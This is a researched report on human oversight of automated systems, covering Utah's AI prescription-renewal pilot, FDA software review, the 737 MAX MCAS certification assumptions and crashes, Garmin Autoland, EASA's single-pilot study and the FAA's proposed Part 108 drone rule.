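Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, says the first phase covers the first 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note from the law firm Dinsmore, says physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and mentions no phase between that and the 10% sample. If the pilot covered 20 classes, physicians would have to check 5,000 renewals in advance under Dinsmore's account.

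Utah's medical board worried that the AI would authorise prescription renewals without enough clinical oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied in April that a physician was approving every renewal in phase one. That answers the concern for now, but not for the later phases, when patients may receive drugs before a physician has reviewed the renewal. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considered whether to require that the AI have access to a patient's existing health records.

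Results from the first five months appeared the same month. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If those rates held for the 1,000 patients in phase two, the AI would approve 720 renewals, and physicians would disagree with about 65 of them in later review. Some disagreements would be minor, but the number seems high for a program that no longer requires advance approval.

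The 91% figure is also uncertain. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who may have accepted some bad recommendations because of automation bias. The state has begun an independent review and would learn more if some physicians assessed the same patients without seeing the AI's recommendations.

### Who approves the software

A company needs the FDA's permission to sell an insulin controller. A trading firm mostly decides for itself whether a program is ready, and no US or EU regulator has to approve the program before it starts trading.

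The FDA's review has more force than Nasdaq's review of quoting programs seems to have had. Diabeloop rewrote parts of its summary, including the sections on permitted uses and clinical testing, after the agency identified deficiencies.

The review is also slow. The FDA cleared DBLG2 about eight months after receiving the application. Even repairs can take months under premarket approval. beudamed's *P080009 S007*, an entry in a database of medical devices, shows that the FDA took six months to approve software changes that fixed three anomalies in SEDASYS. beudamed's *P080009 S012* shows that a later fix took three months. A trading firm that found a fault like Knight's could not wait that long for permission to install a fix.

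Prior review also suits insulin controllers better than trading programs for other reasons. One review covers a product that thousands of patients will use in much the same way, whereas each trading firm has its own programs and changes them often. A securities regulator would also have to examine a lot of secret code, and firms strongly resisted sharing theirs when the CFTC proposed Regulation AT. And a trading firm can lose its own money if it installs a bad program, as Knight did, while the person harmed most by a bad controller is the patient.

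Robinhood's customers are in some ways closer to patients than to trading firms. They use AI agents that somebody else built, cannot easily test them, and bear the losses. No US regulator reviews the agents before customers use them. A full review like the FDA's would be excessive for a $500 account, and the underlying models change too often for one. But the FDA's approach to users would be easier to copy. Before relying on customers to monitor their agents, a broker could test whether ordinary customers notice and stop a mistaken series of purchases.

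## Aircraft automation and the pilot's duty to take over

An airliner has two trained pilots at the controls, and under aviation law they are expected to take over when the automation fails. Manufacturers rely on this when they show that an aircraft is safe. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software acted on false sensor readings, and 346 people died. Boeing had assumed that pilots would immediately recognise and correct such a fault.

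### Responsibility for the flight and for the design

The US rule, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from other flight rules as far as necessary. Most countries have a similar rule. A captain who switches on an autopilot after takeoff is still responsible for the whole flight.

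But the pilot does not choose the aircraft's software and may know little about how it works. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design only after the manufacturer shows that the aircraft meets the FAA's requirements. For large airliners, the general requirement for systems is section 25.1309 of the aviation regulations. The current text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires every "catastrophic" failure condition to be "extremely improbable" and prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause one. It sets looser limits for less serious conditions.

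| Class of failure | Typical effect | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The crew has more work or less control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries, or the crew may be unable to cope | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

These numbers come from guidance, not the regulation itself. The latest version, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes its methods as acceptable but "not the only means" of complying.

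No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead estimate how often a system will fail from the known failure rates of its parts. They have no comparable figure for pilot error. In 2002 a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board) investigates US accidents and is separate from the FAA.

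### How the pilot enters the calculation

Suppose a hypothetical fault pushes an airliner's nose down once in every 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes unless the crew responds correctly. A fleet of 340 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, would fly about a million hours a year and encounter the fault about ten times.

| Crews that fail to respond correctly | Crashes per billion flight hours | Crashes in this fleet |
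|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | One every 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | One every 10 years |
| 1 in 3 | 3,333 | About three a year |

If the manufacturer assumes that every crew will cope, the fault only gives them extra work, so it counts as "major", and a rate of one in 100,000 hours is just within the limit. But if one crew in 100 fails to cope, the same fault causes crashes 100 times as often as the limit for catastrophic failures allows. The manufacturer would then have to make the fault much rarer, for example by adding a second sensor to check the first.

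Pilots would have to handle this fault correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000 to bring it within the catastrophic limit. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet it about once in 125 years, and so would get almost no practice on real flights. Success would depend almost entirely on training and on how clearly the cockpit shows what is wrong.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. It lowered the nose by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds and later extended it to low ones.

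MCAS could activate only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. A falsely high reading from that sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down, even if the other sensor was working properly.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. To stop it for good, they had to use two cutout switches elsewhere in the cockpit. These also disconnected the electric motor, so the pilots then had to turn a wheel by hand to undo what MCAS had done.

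### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", even if the software moved the stabilizer as far as it could. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and could counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls and, if the nose-down movement continued, would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which included using the cutout switches.

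Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance, so the problem went beyond one company's optimism. According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, federal guidance assumed that an "immediate" response would come within four seconds. The committee also found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic.

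Boeing tested the assumptions in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the controls getting heavier and notice the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would have caused several other warnings, so the pilots had only one problem to solve and all the symptoms pointed to it.

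On a real flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall. The false reading made the captain's airspeed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's, which triggered two more alerts. A crew had to work out which problem was real and which procedure to start first. Boeing's safety analysis did not consider how the combination would affect the crew. Citigroup's trader had a milder version of this difficulty when faced with 711 messages at once.

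### Three crews with a false reading

The NTSB describes three flights on which a faulty reading activated MCAS. The first two were consecutive Lion Air flights in the same aircraft.

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
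| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements with the wheel switches | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° | Used the cutout switches, then apparently reversed them | Crashed, 157 dead |

On the first flight, the captain noticed that the aircraft kept lowering its own nose, and he turned off the cutout switches. When he turned them back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched them off again for the rest of the flight. After landing, he told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's list of what he reported does not include the nose-down movements, which were the most dangerous part.

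The next crew's stick shaker was active from takeoff, and they asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for ten seconds. About five seconds after they corrected it, MCAS moved it again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully at the end.

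These pilots were responding to MCAS the whole time, but they did not treat the stabilizer's movements as a runaway. This may be because each movement stopped, whereas Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous one. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the pilots had no reason to suspect it.

The Ethiopian crew knew more because the FAA had issued an emergency directive on November 7, 2018, that described the symptoms of a false reading and told pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them there. The pilots discussed the switches soon after MCAS's second movement and appear to have used them. But the captain had not fully undone MCAS's movements, so the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls to fly level. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up commands from the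 electric motor, so the motor had probably been switched back on. The pilots may have wanted its help to raise the nose. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

The Lion Air pilots lacked information that Boeing, in its safety case, implicitly assumed they had. The Ethiopian pilots had most of it, but had to use it while the control column was shaking, the displays conflicted and the aircraft was becoming hard to control. Each captain had final legal authority over the aircraft, but neither could use it effectively in the time available.

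Two crashes in three flights do not give a reliable failure rate, since investigators looked closely at the first flight only because the next one crashed. But even the crew that landed safely did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and used the cutout switches only after the stabilizer had moved several times.

The NTSB based its account on preliminary accident reports and did not judge the pilots, whose actions other countries' investigators were still examining. Its chairman said only that there was "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and what these crews experienced. Pilot training and airline maintenance may also have contributed to the crashes, but that does little to defend the safety case, because a safeguard should not depend on having a very good crew.

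### What changed before the MAX flew again

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020, under a directive that required new software and other changes. MCAS now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree by too much. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column.

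With these changes, safety depends less on how quickly pilots diagnose a fault. If a sensor fails, MCAS should not activate, and if it does, a pilot can hold the nose up while working out why. The FAA also required simulator training, revised emergency procedures and an alert when the sensor readings differ. Airlines had to test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service.

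Looking beyond this aircraft, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a fault if their safety cases relied on pilots responding immediately. It also recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. Researchers had learned a lot about human performance since the FAA wrote its guidance in 1988, but manufacturers did not have to use those findings to get aircraft certified. In its guidance on automated medical devices, the FDA similarly asks for evidence that users can step in.

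In August 2024 the FAA rewrote section 25.1309 and related rules in a notice in the Federal Register (2024). The main paragraph of the older version, which appears in LegalFix's *§ 25.1309*, required catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable but did not expressly ban those with a single cause. The new version bans them, but that alone would not have caught the MCAS failure, because the ban applies only to catastrophic failures and Boeing had classified this one as major. A manufacturer can still misclassify a fault if it expects too much of pilots.

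### Safer flights and rusty pilots

Flying has become much safer as airliners have become more automated, so the 737 MAX is a poor guide to automation in general. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of dying fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, nearly a fortyfold improvement. Automation explains only part of this, since engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and training also improved. But systems that warn crews about nearby mountains and other aircraft have clearly prevented many collisions.

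IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, accepts part of this argument. In a paper for the UN's aviation agency, it says automation can add safety when two pilots are flying but can't make up for removing one of them. The federation has an obvious interest in keeping pilots employed, but its distinction is reasonable. A collision warning helps a crew that is otherwise working normally, whereas a system that replaces the second pilot has to do everything that pilot might have done.

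Automation also reduces the practice pilots get. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand and read the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, planning the next step and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, but pilots need these skills when the automation stops for no obvious reason.

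Air France flight 447 is the best-known example. In 2009, ice blocked the Airbus's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft without recognising the stall. The NTSB notes that French investigators concluded the series of failure messages had not helped the pilots diagnose the problem quickly. More practice at flying by hand, or a display that clearly showed what had failed, might have saved the flight.

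Airlines could have pilots fly by hand more often, but this would lead to more mistakes if the autopilot makes fewer than pilots do on routine flights. Simulator training avoids that risk, but it prepares pilots only for the failures that instructors think to include, which did not include MCAS failures before the Lion Air crash.

### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's emergency Autoland system for smaller aircraft reverses the usual arrangement, because the automation takes over when the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can activate it by pressing a button, or it can activate itself when the pilot seems unable to respond. It then chooses an airport, radios air traffic control, lands and stops the aircraft.

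Garmin confirmed Autoland's first use in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, near Denver. Two pilots were flying a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with no passengers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025). King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft dates from 1984 and that its owner had added Autoland in February 2025.

Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland activated itself after the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. A person without extra oxygen at that height can think clearly for only a few minutes and may not notice the decline. A pilot in that state might not respond to a request for approval, so a system that waited for one would be least useful in this kind of emergency.

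Both pilots were conscious when Autoland landed their King Air B200, although early reports gave the impression that it had rescued unconscious pilots. The FAA said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had been activated. The pilots could have switched Autoland off, but they let it land the aircraft and monitored it because conditions were complicated. In legal terms, they kept their final authority and exercised it by letting the automation continue. The aircraft's operator praised their "exceptional judgment" in a statement quoted in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025).

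One landing shows that the system can work outside tests, but not how often it will. It is also weak evidence that the system prevented a crash, since the pilots were able to fly. A backup like this can be worth having without being nearly perfect. If it worked in 99 out of 100 cases in which a lone pilot had collapsed, it would save 99 aircraft that would probably have crashed. The same success rate was far too low for the pilots in the earlier calculation because the design itself created the emergencies in that case.

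### One pilot awake

If automation can land a small aircraft by itself, an airline might reasonably ask why it needs two pilots awake during the cruise. EU rules require two pilots on all jets and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights need fewer pilots.

*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises a study that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned on this idea. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed and interviewed people in the industry, and ran two simulator experiments. They assumed that one pilot would be away from the controls for up to 150 minutes at a time, including time to wake up and be briefed.

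The first difficulty is noticing that the pilot who is awake has become ill. In an earlier simulation, a colleague in the next seat took 90 seconds on average to notice. A colleague can see that someone is sweating or pressing the wrong buttons, and can ask what is wrong. Cameras and heart monitors are not yet as accurate. Software could look for illogical commands, but a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time during a quiet cruise, so their absence doesn't show whether the pilot is ill.

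Somebody then has to wake the other pilot, who may be groggy for up to 35 minutes. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 525 kilometres in that time. The simulator experiment found no effect of grogginess on crews' performance, but it had few participants. In another experiment, most pilots found it hard to wait out a fixed recovery period. Several called the rule artificial, especially when the person waking up was the captain. Their objection is understandable, since the captain has final authority over the aircraft but would have to wait before acting in an emergency.

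Rutten and colleagues found no good substitute for the checks that two pilots make on each other's work. They also noted that healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours, but a pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for longer than that. If the need became urgent, that pilot would effectively be incapacitated while the resting pilot was still waking up.

The study concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". It did not show that flights with one pilot awake would be more dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well those would work. But the manufacturers want to remove an existing safeguard, so it seems right that they should have to produce the evidence.

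EASA accepted the conclusion for present cockpits. It now wants manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces the crew's workload and automatically monitors their alertness, and to prove its benefits on flights that still have two pilots. The agency has moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). It has also proposed its first rules for AI in aviation, which cover systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to the public comments.

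### Who supervises a delivery drone

A drone has nobody on board to take over, so the law has to specify who on the ground is responsible. Most commercial drones in the US must stay within sight of the pilot or a chain of observers unless the FAA grants an individual waiver, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would make flights beyond that limit routine for uses such as deliveries, farming and inspections.

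The Part 108 rule was not yet final on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House office that reviews regulations had been considering it since July 10. The final version may differ from the proposal.

The proposal divides the pilot's job between two roles. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. Flight coordinators would directly oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate, but both would have to pass security checks.

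The FAA calls the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the drones, as quoted in Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*. The wording closely follows the rule for pilots, but a captain has authority over one aircraft and sits in it, while an operations supervisor might have authority over hundreds of flights a day and see none of them. The supervisor's job is closer to that of a registered principal at a broker-dealer, who answers for a type of business and reviews only some of its trades, though the principal, unlike the supervisor, has to pass an examination.

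The flight coordinator has to notice a problem in time. The FAA would consider case by case any proposal to fly several drones at once. If one coordinator oversaw 20 drones and each needed two minutes of attention an hour, the coordinator would be busy for 40 minutes of every hour, and some of the problems would overlap. A sudden storm could affect all 20 drones at once. The number of drones per person therefore matters more than the coordinator's title, and it should depend on how safely a drone can hover, land or return by itself while it waits for attention.

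A drone's design would also get a lighter review than an airliner's. Drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds with their load would not need the usual airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers would instead test them against industry standards accepted by the FAA. The lighter review is easier to justify for a small drone over farmland than for a heavy one over a town, and the FAA proposes stricter conditions where more people live.

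Automation would do most of the collision avoidance. The drones would have to detect and give way to aircraft that broadcast their position electronically. Ryan reports that in some circumstances, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone. The exceptions include flights to and from airports and flights over the most densely populated areas.

That could leave a pilot with a duty that is very hard to carry out. Suppose a crop-spraying aircraft and a delivery drone approach each other at a combined 180 knots, and the pilot first spots the drone half a nautical mile away. The pilot has ten seconds to avoid it, but according to longstanding FAA advice, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise a collision course and move out of the way. Equipment that broadcasts the aircraft's position would solve much of the problem by letting the drone move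 instead, though the aircraft's owner would have to pay for it.

The FAA asked for more comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid each other.
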